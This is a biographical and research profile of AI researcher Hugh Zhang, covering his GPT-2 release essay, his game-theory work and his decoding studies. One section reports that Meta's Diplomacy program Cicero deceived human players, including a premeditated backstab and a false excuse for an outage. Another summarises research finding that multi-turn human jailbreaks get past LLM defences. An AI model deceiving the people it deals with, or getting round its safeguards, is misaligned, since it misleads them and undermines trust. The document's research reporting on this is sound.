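# Hugh Zhang: career, research and public writing on AI

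## Career, The Gradient and the case for releasing GPT-2

Hugh Zhang is an artificial intelligence researcher who has worked on game theory and, more recently, on ways to test and improve language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a student at Stanford, he co-founded The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, and in 2019 he published an essay there urging OpenAI to release a model it was holding back. He has also worked with researchers at Google and Meta, been a PhD candidate at Harvard and done evaluation research at Scale AI. A copy of his personal site saved in April 2026 gives his latest documented role as "member of technical staff" at a "stealth AI startup". Neither the company's name nor a later update had surfaced by early December 2026.

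A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some opening words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write text, software picks one of these words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and much of Zhang's recent work examines how far those scores can be trusted.

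His earlier work drew on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to good outcomes. The system starts with a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, learned partly this way, after first imitating human games. Zhang, a lifelong Go player, traces his interest in AI to that match.

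### Career

Zhang spent a gap year before college as a software engineer at Asana, which makes project-management software. At Stanford he joined the natural language processing group, where he co-wrote *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019), which introduced a single score for the quality and variety of machine-written text. His 2020 senior honors thesis, in economics, was about how players of a game can reach an equilibrium by learning.

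The author lists on Zhang's papers show when he worked with large technology companies, but not his job titles. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) lists him at both Stanford and the lab Google Brain. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Lerer and Brown, 2022) lists him at Harvard and notes in a footnote that he did the work mainly while at Facebook AI Research, the lab of the company now called Meta. The 2022 paper on Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, also includes him among its many authors.

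The computer scientist David Parkes advised Zhang at Harvard. Their paper *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) applied an idea from reinforcement learning to language models by having a model learn from its own written reasoning. Zhang held a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship. On May 31, 2023, Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, named him one of its first 22 graduate fellows (Kempner Institute, 2023). The fellows receive mentorship, computing resources and funding through the sixth year of graduate school. Zhang writes that he "was a PhD candidate", and no available record shows that he completed the degree.

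He then became a researcher at Scale AI. According to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), the company built its business on the data and human evaluations that developers use to train leading models, and now also builds AI applications for companies and governments. Zhang was there by 2024, when he, Da and colleagues had people write new math problems to check whether models had memorized an older set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta. Zhang had left Scale by April 2026.

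### The Gradient

A group of students and researchers at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory started The Gradient in 2017. Its editorial page credits Zhang and Andrey Kurenkov, then a PhD student in Stanford's vision and learning lab, as cofounders. (The page also lists Zhang as a Harvard graduate student, which is out of date.) In *A Note from the Editors*, the founders complained that AI research was confined to dense technical papers that were hard for outsiders to approach, while the popular press relied on science fiction and sensationalism. They proposed to publish accessible overviews of new research that kept the technical content, and to give researchers a place to publish informed opinions.

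Volunteers still run The Gradient as a nonprofit. They have also produced a podcast and a newsletter, and set up a server on the social network Mastodon. The newsletter had more than 62,000 subscribers in July 2026.

Zhang himself wrote *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* for The Gradient in 2018. In it, he explained how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley had altered a recording with noise too faint for people to notice, making a speech recognizer transcribe whatever they chose. He thought the danger was limited for the time being because the attack failed when the altered recording was played over a loudspeaker, and because voice-controlled devices can require confirmation before acting.

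### The case for releasing GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI's staff expected that other groups could reproduce the model and hoped mainly that withholding it would allow time for discussion, but wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today".

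Zhang responded that month with *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He used "open source" to mean publishing the full model so that anyone could run, study and build on it.

Zhang began by sorting dangerous technologies into two classes. Destructive ones do physical harm, and his examples were chemical weapons, lab-engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and the atom bomb. For the worst of these, he accepted heavy restrictions on materials, such as uranium, and on knowledge, such as instructions for making antibiotic-resistant bacteria. He thought that declining to publish would not be enough alone, even for these technologies, because others would rediscover the result within years or months unless an outside force stopped them.

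Zhang classed deepfakes, Photoshop and the printing press as deceptive technologies, which work on people's minds. He recommended publicizing such technologies, arguing that a trick loses most of its power once the audience knows it exists. People who know about photo editing are unlikely to believe a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin could deceive the public by removing executed rivals from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave high school students the same power, but society came through "relatively unscathed", which Zhang attributed to everybody having heard of Photoshop. He suspected that the same would happen with synthetic voices, images and text.

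He then placed GPT-2 in the deceptive class, but also argued that it was too weak to do much harm. OpenAI's showcase sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Zhang pointed out that its first sentence implies the animals have one horn each while its second gives them four, and that it dates the discovery to two centuries ago although the prompt presents it as recent. OpenAI had picked the best of several attempts, and an absurd prompt makes absurd sentences harder to notice. He acknowledged that GPT-2 was "a cut above" any other text generator he had seen, but said none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse. He was also not persuaded that it was better than existing open models such as Google's BERT, because OpenAI had not published the comparisons needed to settle this.

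A correction at the end of the essay weakens the suggestion that OpenAI's choice of samples made GPT-2 look better than it was. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, told Zhang that he had linked to the wrong page of sample outputs. Zhang then acknowledged that the raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories" and changed the text to match. The correction does not affect the contradictions about horns and dates.

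Zhang's last argument was that withholding GPT-2 could do harm. AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on one another's code, and if a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. Open code also lets outsiders check surprising claims. Zhang conceded that nobody would doubt OpenAI's word about GPT-2, but he argued that the company had earned that trust through earlier open work and that less scrupulous groups could exploit a norm of secrecy. He also thought release would educate the public. Few people outside the field read OpenAI's research blog, but a website of AI-generated faces, built on open code, had reached a large audience.

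He did allow exceptions, arguing that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never become easy to obtain. For an especially dangerous deceptive technology, he thought a short delay between publishing the paper and releasing the code might keep attackers from using it before the public became aware of it. If OpenAI believed that GPT-2 was such a case, he argued, it should commit to a release date in the near future.

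Others also made the case for release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching organization fast.ai, set out arguments for release because that side had so far received little thoughtful input, but it took no position on whether OpenAI had chosen wrongly.

### Awareness as a defense

The Gradient also published a direct rebuttal, Eric Zelikman's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman, then a Stanford student, thanked Zhang for feedback on it.

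As evidence of GPT-2's strength, Zelikman cited its score on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model must guess a missing word from a long passage. Performance is usually measured by perplexity, where a score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten words. The previous record was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. This large gain makes Zhang's doubt that GPT-2 was superior to earlier models look strained, at least for long passages, but it does not show that GPT-2's text was good enough to fool anyone.

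Zelikman worried mainly about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. When fake comments flooded the US Federal Communications Commission during its fight over net neutrality, they were recognizable by their near-identical wording. Hiring people to write varied comments is slow and expensive. A model like GPT-2 could produce short, varied, plausible comments in any quantity, and a short comment has little room for the contradictions that Zhang found in the unicorn story.

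The comparison with Photoshop is weakest for unremarkable claims. Zhang's two examples of fakes that awareness would protect him from are Putin riding a bear and Barack Obama speaking Chinese, which anyone who remembers that fakery is possible can reject as implausible. But "I support this bill" is a plausible comment, and a reader who knows that machines can write such sentences may still have no means of telling which of four hundred comments a person wrote. Zelikman added that photographs mostly back up what people say in words, so distrust of words would do far more harm. He liked none of the available remedies: verifying every user would end anonymity, relying on circles of trusted friends would reinforce echo chambers, and nobody wants to write an essay each time they comment.

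Fraud raises a different difficulty, because a language model can lower the cost of scams enough to outweigh greater public awareness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam message costs one cent to produce and send, one recipient in 10,000 falls for it, and each victim loses $50. The sender takes in half a cent per message and loses money. If awareness halves the number of victims while a language model cuts the cost to a tenth of a cent, the sender takes in a quarter of a cent per message and makes a profit. Each recipient is less likely to be fooled, but fraud increases because the scam is now worth sending.

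In August 2019, OpenAI published a six-month report that included a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. In the study, 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure overstates what the model could do unaided. It also doesn't show how much a warning would have helped. Still, the eleven-point gap is small for a model that Zhang had thought too incoherent to misuse.

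Detection software was not yet accurate enough to make up for readers' difficulties either. OpenAI put its accuracy in the low to mid 90 percent range and thought a working system would need 99.9% or better. A system would need such high accuracy because most text is genuine. If 10,000 of a million comments come from a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds catches 9,500 of the fakes but wrongly flags 49,500 comments by people, so about five in six flagged comments are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, the share falls to about one in eleven.

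Later events gave more support to Zhang's practical conclusion. OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November 2019, while research partners studied the risks. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual instances, and it cautioned that it could not be aware of every threat. The full model thus came out within nine months without visible disaster. One would expect that outcome if Zhang was right, but also if the delay had done some good. Zhang had himself allowed for a short delay, but he wanted the release date fixed in advance, whereas OpenAI based each step on what it had learned from the one before.

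Zhang was right that others could replicate GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Zelikman had also expected replication, and admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to gain from mass-produced text could pay for their own models. Withholding the model therefore mainly hindered people with little money, including students as well as petty fraudsters.

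The claim that release helps research and informs the public also holds up. Soon after the May release, a developer named Adam King put up a website where anyone could type a sentence and watch GPT-2 continue it, which is close to the kind of public education Zhang had in mind. Release also helped Zhang's own research, since his study at Google used the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in August.

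### Models that fit both classes

Zhang could easily classify GPT-2 because it only wrote passable prose. He observed in 2019 that fears about AI misuse, apart from autonomous weapons, tended to concern deception. A general-purpose model that writes persuasive letters, finds flaws in software and explains laboratory methods is much harder to classify, because its class depends on what a user asks it to do.

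Zhang's own reasoning suggests that if a model has both deceptive and destructive uses, and its developer can only publish all of it or none, the destructive uses should decide whether to release it. He listed instructions for making resistant bacteria among the knowledge to restrict, and it should not matter whether they are in a document or a model produces them on request. Public awareness does not protect against a pathogen. It gives some protection against a cyberattack, because people who learn of a flaw can repair it, but they have to fix each vulnerable machine and may not finish before the attack. A reader who accepts every premise of the 2019 essay could therefore oppose the release of a sufficiently capable model today.

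The developer can take a middle course by running the model on its own computers and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Zhang has since helped show how often people can get around such refusals, in a 2024 workshop paper with eight co-authors, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. By his summary, people who kept a conversation going over several turns got past the defenses more than 70% of the time, although the reported failure rates for the same defenses against automated, single-message attacks were in the single digits. Hosting the model still lets a company repair it or shut it down, which it cannot do with copies that people have downloaded.

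By 2026 the argument was about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download even if the training data and code stay private. When Scale appointed its new chief executive in July, Axios described a tense moment for the industry, with concerns about continued access to open-weight systems, a major security breach from an OpenAI model, and a letter supporting slower development signed by several technology executives, including founders of leading AI laboratories. The concern about access resembles the fear Zhang voiced in 2019 that his field would turn from an open system into a closed one. The security breach, however, is hard to classify as deception.

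Zhang's current view on releasing models is unknown, as no later statement of his on the subject has come to light. The essay shows only what he thought in February 2019 about GPT-2, a model that contradicted itself about how many horns a unicorn has. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale kept their new math problems private and promised to publish them by June 2025 at the latest. He had asked OpenAI to set the same kind of fixed date, but the Scale group's reason for withholding the problems was to keep them out of models' training data.

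## Research on games and equilibria

Alongside his work on language models, Zhang studied a simple form of learning in games. After each round, a player works out how much better other moves would have done and becomes more likely to choose the better ones in later rounds. Zhang researched what outcomes this learning leads to, how to speed it up, and when a method that needs less computation is good enough. He also joined the large Meta team that built Cicero.

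### Regret and equilibrium

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. The game of Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine. Swerving then earns an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2, or about 4.67, and going straight earns the same, 2/3 × 7, so neither driver has a reason to change.

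In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of moves at random and privately tells each driver only her own. Suppose the mediator is equally likely to draw "both swerve", "only the first goes straight" and "only the second goes straight". A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns her 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying earns her 6 or 2, an average of 4, while going straight earns 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, never crash and earn 5 each on average. Drivers who randomize independently cannot produce this pattern of moves.

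A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. It requires only that no player can do better by committing to one fixed move before hearing the recommendation than by agreeing in advance to follow it. The two conditions are equivalent when each player has only two moves, so an example that separates them needs a third. Suppose drivers can also swerve late, which works like swerving but scores half a point less because the car gets scraped. Suppose too that the mediator flips a coin to decide who goes straight and tells the other driver to swerve late. A driver who follows the mediator gets 7 or 1.5 points, an average of 4.25. Always swerving would average 4, and always going straight or always swerving late would average 3.5, so each driver does better by agreeing in advance to follow the mediator. But a driver who is told to swerve late would gain half a point by swerving at once,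 so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium.

Players can reach such equilibria without a mediator by tracking regret, which is how much better a player would have done by always playing some other fixed action. In regret matching, a player adds up her regret for each action over all past rounds, then plays each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. Suppose both drivers start by going straight. Each earns 0 and would have earned 2 by swerving, so both swerve in the second round. Each then earns 6 but would have earned 7 by going straight. The totals are now 2 for swerving and 1 for going straight, so each driver swerves with probability 2/3 in the third round. Suppose the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. The first driver would have earned 1 less by swerving, so her totals are now equal at 1 and she is equally likely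 to choose either action in the next round. The second driver would have earned 2 less by going straight, so his total for going straight falls to −1 and he is certain to swerve in the next round.

The drivers' moves may never stop changing, but if every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of all their rounds approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To reach correlated equilibria, players instead track internal regret, which is how much they would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time they played it. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Computing a Nash equilibrium is so hard in general that researchers often settle for correlated or coarse correlated equilibria.

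### The forgiving mediator

Regret matching in this form suits games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, 2022) extended it to games played over several moves. The paper is Zhang's 2020 Stanford honors thesis, which Gabriel Carroll supervised and which won the John G. Sobieski Award for Creative Thinking.

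In a long game, a mediator can reveal each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it concerns. Definitions of equilibrium for such games differ in what happens after a player ignores a recommendation. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed in 2008, the mediator stops advising her. In Forges's earlier autonomous correlated equilibrium, the advice continues but may no longer be good. Zhang's forgiving correlated equilibrium requires the advice to remain the player's best choice even after she has disobeyed, provided that everyone else obeys. He compared the mediator to Google Maps, which works out a new route after a missed turn instead of shutting off. This is the strictest of the three conditions, so a procedure that reaches forgiving equilibria also satisfies the other two.

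In Zhang's procedure, each player draws up a complete plan before every round, starting with her first decision. For each later decision, she applies regret matching only to the past rounds in which she had planned the same moves up to that point. Zhang proved that if a player can't gain by changing any single move, even after she has already deviated, then she can't gain by changing a series of moves either. It is therefore enough to drive the regret for single moves to zero. The record of play then converges, with high probability, to the set of forgiving correlated equilibria, and players don't need to know each other's payoffs.

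The method's drawback is its memory use, since the number of possible move histories can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Zhang also gave a version that needs far less memory but reaches only extensive-form correlated equilibria. It closely resembles a procedure that Celli and colleagues developed independently at the same time and described in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020). They built theirs from "regret circuits", a way of combining small regret-minimizing procedures into larger ones.

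In *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) presented their procedure as the first of its kind to reach extensive-form correlated equilibria. Zhang has also described his work as a first, but he shares the credit on his site, placing his thesis "alongside" the work of Celli's group. The forgiving equilibrium and the procedure for reaching it are the more distinctive part of the thesis. Zhang supported them with proofs and ran no experiments.

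### Choosing weights greedily

Regret matching can be slow. It guarantees only that average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so cutting regret to a tenth may take a hundred times as many rounds. Poor early rounds also stay in the average. Earlier methods reduced their influence with a fixed schedule, for example by counting the hundredth round 100 times as much as the first. In a 2022 paper, Zhang, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown instead chose each round's weight after seeing its regrets.

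They measured the distance from equilibrium with a "potential", the sum of the squares of all players' positive average regrets, and gave each new round the weight that minimizes it. In the first two rounds of Chicken above, the crash left each driver with a regret of 2 for not swerving, and the next round left each with a regret of 1 for not going straight. If the crash has weight 1 and the next round has weight w, the average regrets are 2/(1 + w) and w/(1 + w), and each driver contributes (4 + w²)/(1 + w)² to the potential. This is 1.25 with equal weights and lowest, at 0.8, when w = 4, so the method gives the second round four times the weight of the crash. If one driver then swerves while the other goes straight, neither has any regret for that round, and the method gives it practically all the weight.

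The greedy method still converges because it can always choose a weight of 1. Under ordinary regret matching, a new round with weight 1 raises the potential of the summed regrets by at most a fixed amount, regardless of earlier rounds. The greedy method chooses another weight only when that gives a lower average potential, so the same bound holds in every round. The proof does not establish that the method converges faster; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

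The large gains came mainly in randomly generated games. In ten seven-player games with random payoffs, the greedy method approached correlated equilibria several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. In random two-player zero-sum games, its regret was more than ten times lower after about 1,000 rounds, even after accounting for the extra computing time. The method may do unusually well in random games because a table of random payoffs for seven players is likely to contain some outcomes that suit everyone, which the method can exploit. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that regret stayed higher in games where the players' interests conflicted more.

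They also tested positions from Diplomacy, limiting each player to ten likely moves. The method was again orders of magnitude faster at finding coarse correlated equilibria, but the gain was smaller in a two-player version, where it reached Nash equilibria in a half to a third as many rounds. Some older methods beat it in two-player zero-sum games when each round used the players' full probabilities instead of one sampled move, though that takes too much computation with seven players. In games of chance, the method can also favor rounds in which the players were just lucky if each round samples only some of the possible deals.

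### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, without binding promises, and then all submit their orders at once. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can become unbeatable in a two-player zero-sum game, but in Diplomacy it may learn habits that human allies find baffling. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, a program from Meta that combines a language model with a strategic planner.

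The planner and the language model exchange information. The planner passes the model an "intent", a list of moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is addressing, and the model writes a message to match. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model may write a message to Italy requesting that support. The team trained the model on 40,408 online games with dialogue, using software to label the messages with the moves they implied.

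The conversation in turn shapes Cicero's plans. A second model uses it to predict what a person in each player's position would do, and the planner adjusts these predictions toward moves that would serve each player better. It assumes that a player maximizes expected payoff minus λ times a measure of how far her strategy departs from the human prediction, so a larger λ keeps the forecast closer to that prediction. Cicero then chooses a strong move for itself in response, and it recomputes its plans after every message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce, and its plan depended on the answer. When England agreed, Cicero planned to pull back its fleet and armies, and when England refused, it planned to attack. When England asked for concessions that would have left Cicero exposed, it planned to withdraw the fleet but keep the armies in place.

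Between August and October 2022, the team entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Each player's score was a share of the total, based on the square of the number of centers they held. An even split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, came second among the 19 who played at least five, and won an eight-game tournament.

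The paper lists its 26 authors alphabetically and marks many of them, including Zhang, as equal contributors. Its statement of contributions names him as one of 19 people who developed the algorithms, code and experiments, but not as one of those who wrote the paper. It does not specify which part of the technical work each person did.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". They had trained the intent-labeling model on exchanges in which players seemed truthful, and during play they tied each message to Cicero's current planned move. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it did not lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly.

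Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this after reading transcripts of the games. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was reassured, it told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues called this premeditated because the plan with Germany came before the promise. They also cited broken agreements and a message in which Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

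Cicero's design makes such cases less surprising. It recomputed its plans after every message, so a promise that matched the plan when sent could be out of date minutes later. Its stated moves for future turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner. A filter also blocked messages that would weaken Cicero's position, including those that gave away an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

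The transcripts show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 new games, 20 of which Cicero won. The human players knew that they faced a program. Software compared the moves players promised with the moves they made, and flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Yet people suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from humans. Cicero was also less persuasive, as people followed 10.9% of its suggestions to change their moves, compared with 21.1% of those from other people.

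These figures are less favorable to Cicero than they first appear. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the software missed false offers of alliance and deceptions that unfolded over a long conversation, the kinds Park and colleagues described. Cicero also sent far more messages than people did, which lowers its rate per message. Cicero averaged about 1.3 flagged cases per game, and a human player averaged about 1.4.

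The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that Cicero's makers aimed for honesty, but classifies the system as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe. By that standard the critics are right, and the claim that Cicero would never backstab is wrong. "Largely honest" is easier to defend if it means that most messages matched Cicero's current plan, but a human ally would want a stronger promise than that.

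### Choosing between two ways of learning

Cicero's planner could treat each turn of Diplomacy as a separate game because everyone sees the whole board. Poker is harder to divide this way because the meaning of a bet depends on how the opponent plays each hand she might be holding. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) presents an algorithm that identifies which parts of a game need more computation. Luca D'Amico-Wong and Zhang contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind and David Parkes.

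Boltzmann Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that takes relatively little computation. It estimates the long-run reward of each action and chooses actions with higher estimates more often. After each move, it shifts that action's estimate toward the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. This is enough when the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of each result. In poker, however, the value of a bluff changes as opponents learn to call it, and the method can fail to settle on an equilibrium.

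Counterfactual regret minimization handles this by minimizing regret separately at every decision point. It weights each regret by the chance that the other players and the deal would allow the game to reach that point. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. However, the basic version updates the whole tree of possible games in each round. With three actions at each of ten steps, that can mean 3¹⁰, or 59,049, updates per round, while Q-learning needs about ten.

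ABCs, short for "Adaptive Branching through Child stationarity", chooses between the two separately for each action in each situation. It records the rewards and hidden states, such as the opponent's cards, that follow the action, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether those from the first and second halves of training come from the same distribution. The algorithm always follows one sampled action to the end of the game. It explores the alternatives further only where the test detects a change, and there it also corrects its estimates as counterfactual regret minimization does.

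D'Amico-Wong and colleagues proved that, in a stationary environment, ABCs is slower than Q-learning by at most a factor proportional to the number of actions. They also proved that a modified version reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but only if it can detect stationarity perfectly, which the chi-squared test cannot do.

The experiments used the imperfect test. On Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, ABCs did about as well as Q-learning. In two simplified forms of poker, and in rock-paper-scissors with double rewards for winning with rock, it roughly matched counterfactual regret methods, while Q-learning failed. Its clearest advantage came when each round consisted of Cartpole followed by poker, where only ABCs solved both efficiently. Q-learning failed at the poker, one regret-based method wasted computation exploring Cartpole, and another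 learned neither game well. All the tasks were small enough to run on a laptop, and the team left Go and full-scale poker for future work.

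## Diversity, search and extra computation in language models

Zhang's early work on language models tried to measure quality and variety together, since either measure alone can mislead. Human raters who see one sentence at a time would prefer a chatbot that answers every remark with "I don't know" to one that picks its words almost at random, because the first writes good English and the second mostly produces nonsense. Yet the random chatbot would score higher on a measure of variety because it never repeats itself. Zhang's later work used variety to solve problems, by having a model make many different attempts or reason at greater length.

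### One score for quality and variety

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a score called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). It is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier when it tries to tell sentences written by people from an equal number written by a model. A model scores 1 if the two kinds of sentence are indistinguishable, because the classifier is then wrong half the time, and 0 if the classifier is never wrong.

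The best classifier for telling human sentences from a model's needs to know only how likely a person is to write each sentence and how likely the model is. It guesses "person" when the human probability is larger. Researchers can compute the model's probability directly. To estimate the human probability, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, these averages closely tracked how often the sentences occurred, with a correlation of 0.92. The team then guessed whether a person or the model wrote each sentence by looking at the 16 sentences closest to it in rating and model probability.

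HUSE needs both human ratings and model probabilities. Suppose people write four good headlines for a news story equally often, while a model always writes the first of the four. Ratings alone can't separate the model from the people, so the model would score a perfect 1. A classifier that also uses the model's probabilities labels the first headline "machine" and the others "person". It is wrong only on the quarter of human headlines that match the model's, which is an eighth of all the headlines, so HUSE is 0.25. Model probabilities alone can't distinguish gibberish from a good sentence to which the model assigns the same probability.

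Hashimoto and colleagues found the same problem in a real headline-writing model when they lowered its temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words with their original probabilities. At 0.5, three words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would have about 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the quality part of the score, which uses only human ratings, from 0.58 to 0.92. But the diversity part fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26. The model would have seemed much better if judged by human ratings alone, even though its output had become easier to tell from human writing.

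A low HUSE score proves that a model differs from human writers, but a model can score high and still differ from them, because human ratings only estimate how often people write a sentence. The method is also expensive, as it can take 20 or more raters per sentence.

### The likelihood trap

Temperature sampling, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling are decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each next word from a language model's probabilities. Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely words at each step. Nucleus sampling considers the most likely words whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 90%, so it considers more words when the probabilities are more spread out. Comparing the methods is difficult because each has a setting that trades variety for quality, and one method may look better only because its user chose a more cautious setting.

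Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal levels of variety, which they measured by entropy, the unpredictability of the output. They had a mid-sized GPT-2 continue 48 prompts of 20 words each, using five settings for each of four methods. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated almost 10,000 continuations, yielding more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons. When the settings allowed a lot of variety, the established methods did about equally well. When they allowed less, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities produced the most varied text, which was also rated lowest.

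When workers rated 100 passages across a wide range of probabilities, the ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap. In one example, the prompt described the Atlanta Falcons' unbeaten start to the 2015 season. A sensible continuation about the team's players had a moderate probability, while a far more probable one soon began repeating the prompt word for word. Researchers in translation and image captioning already knew of such failures, but Zhang and colleagues measured how ratings changed across the whole range of probabilities.

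The fourth method, selective sampling, was the team's own. It generated whole passages, discarded those probable enough to fall into the trap, and favored the more probable of the rest. It did worse than the other methods. One likely reason is that the team used the same cutoff for every prompt, which for some prompts removed nearly half of the passages and left the poorer ones.

The study covered only one model and very short passages, and raters often disagreed. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) later found a trade-off between diversity and quality in translation and summarization, but in open-ended writing the two seemed to depend on each other. This fits poorly with the earlier study, whose task was open-ended. The later paper gave more support to the likelihood trap, finding that more probable stories were worse over part of the range of probabilities.

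### Learning addition from its own answers

A policy improvement operator is a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, so that repeating it keeps producing gains. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, used search in this way. By looking ahead through possible moves, it found better ones than its neural network would choose at once. It then trained the network to choose those moves immediately, and searching with the improved network found better moves still. Zhang and Parkes proposed that a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, could take the place of search. They tested the idea on addition:

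1. Ordinary software gives the model correct examples of sums with up to six digits. The model learns to write the answer directly, and also to carry out one step of school addition. For 141 + 123, it adds the last digits to get 4, which leaves 14 + 12.
2. The model applies the written steps to seven-digit sums. It can do this almost perfectly, although it can't yet answer such sums directly.
3. The researchers train the model on the answers it has worked out, so that it learns to give them without the steps.
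4. Once the model does well enough on a test, the process repeats with eight-digit sums, then nine, with no further correct examples to learn from.

If a wrong answer enters the training data, the next version of the model learns it and makes more mistakes, a problem Zhang and Parkes called error avalanching. To guard against this, the model first guesses each answer five times, after one written step, after two, and so on up to five, and takes the majority answer. A mistake in the fourth step affects only the last two guesses. The model then solves the same sum with the numbers swapped, and the software discards both sums if the answers differ. These checks catch inconsistent mistakes but would miss one that the model makes every time.

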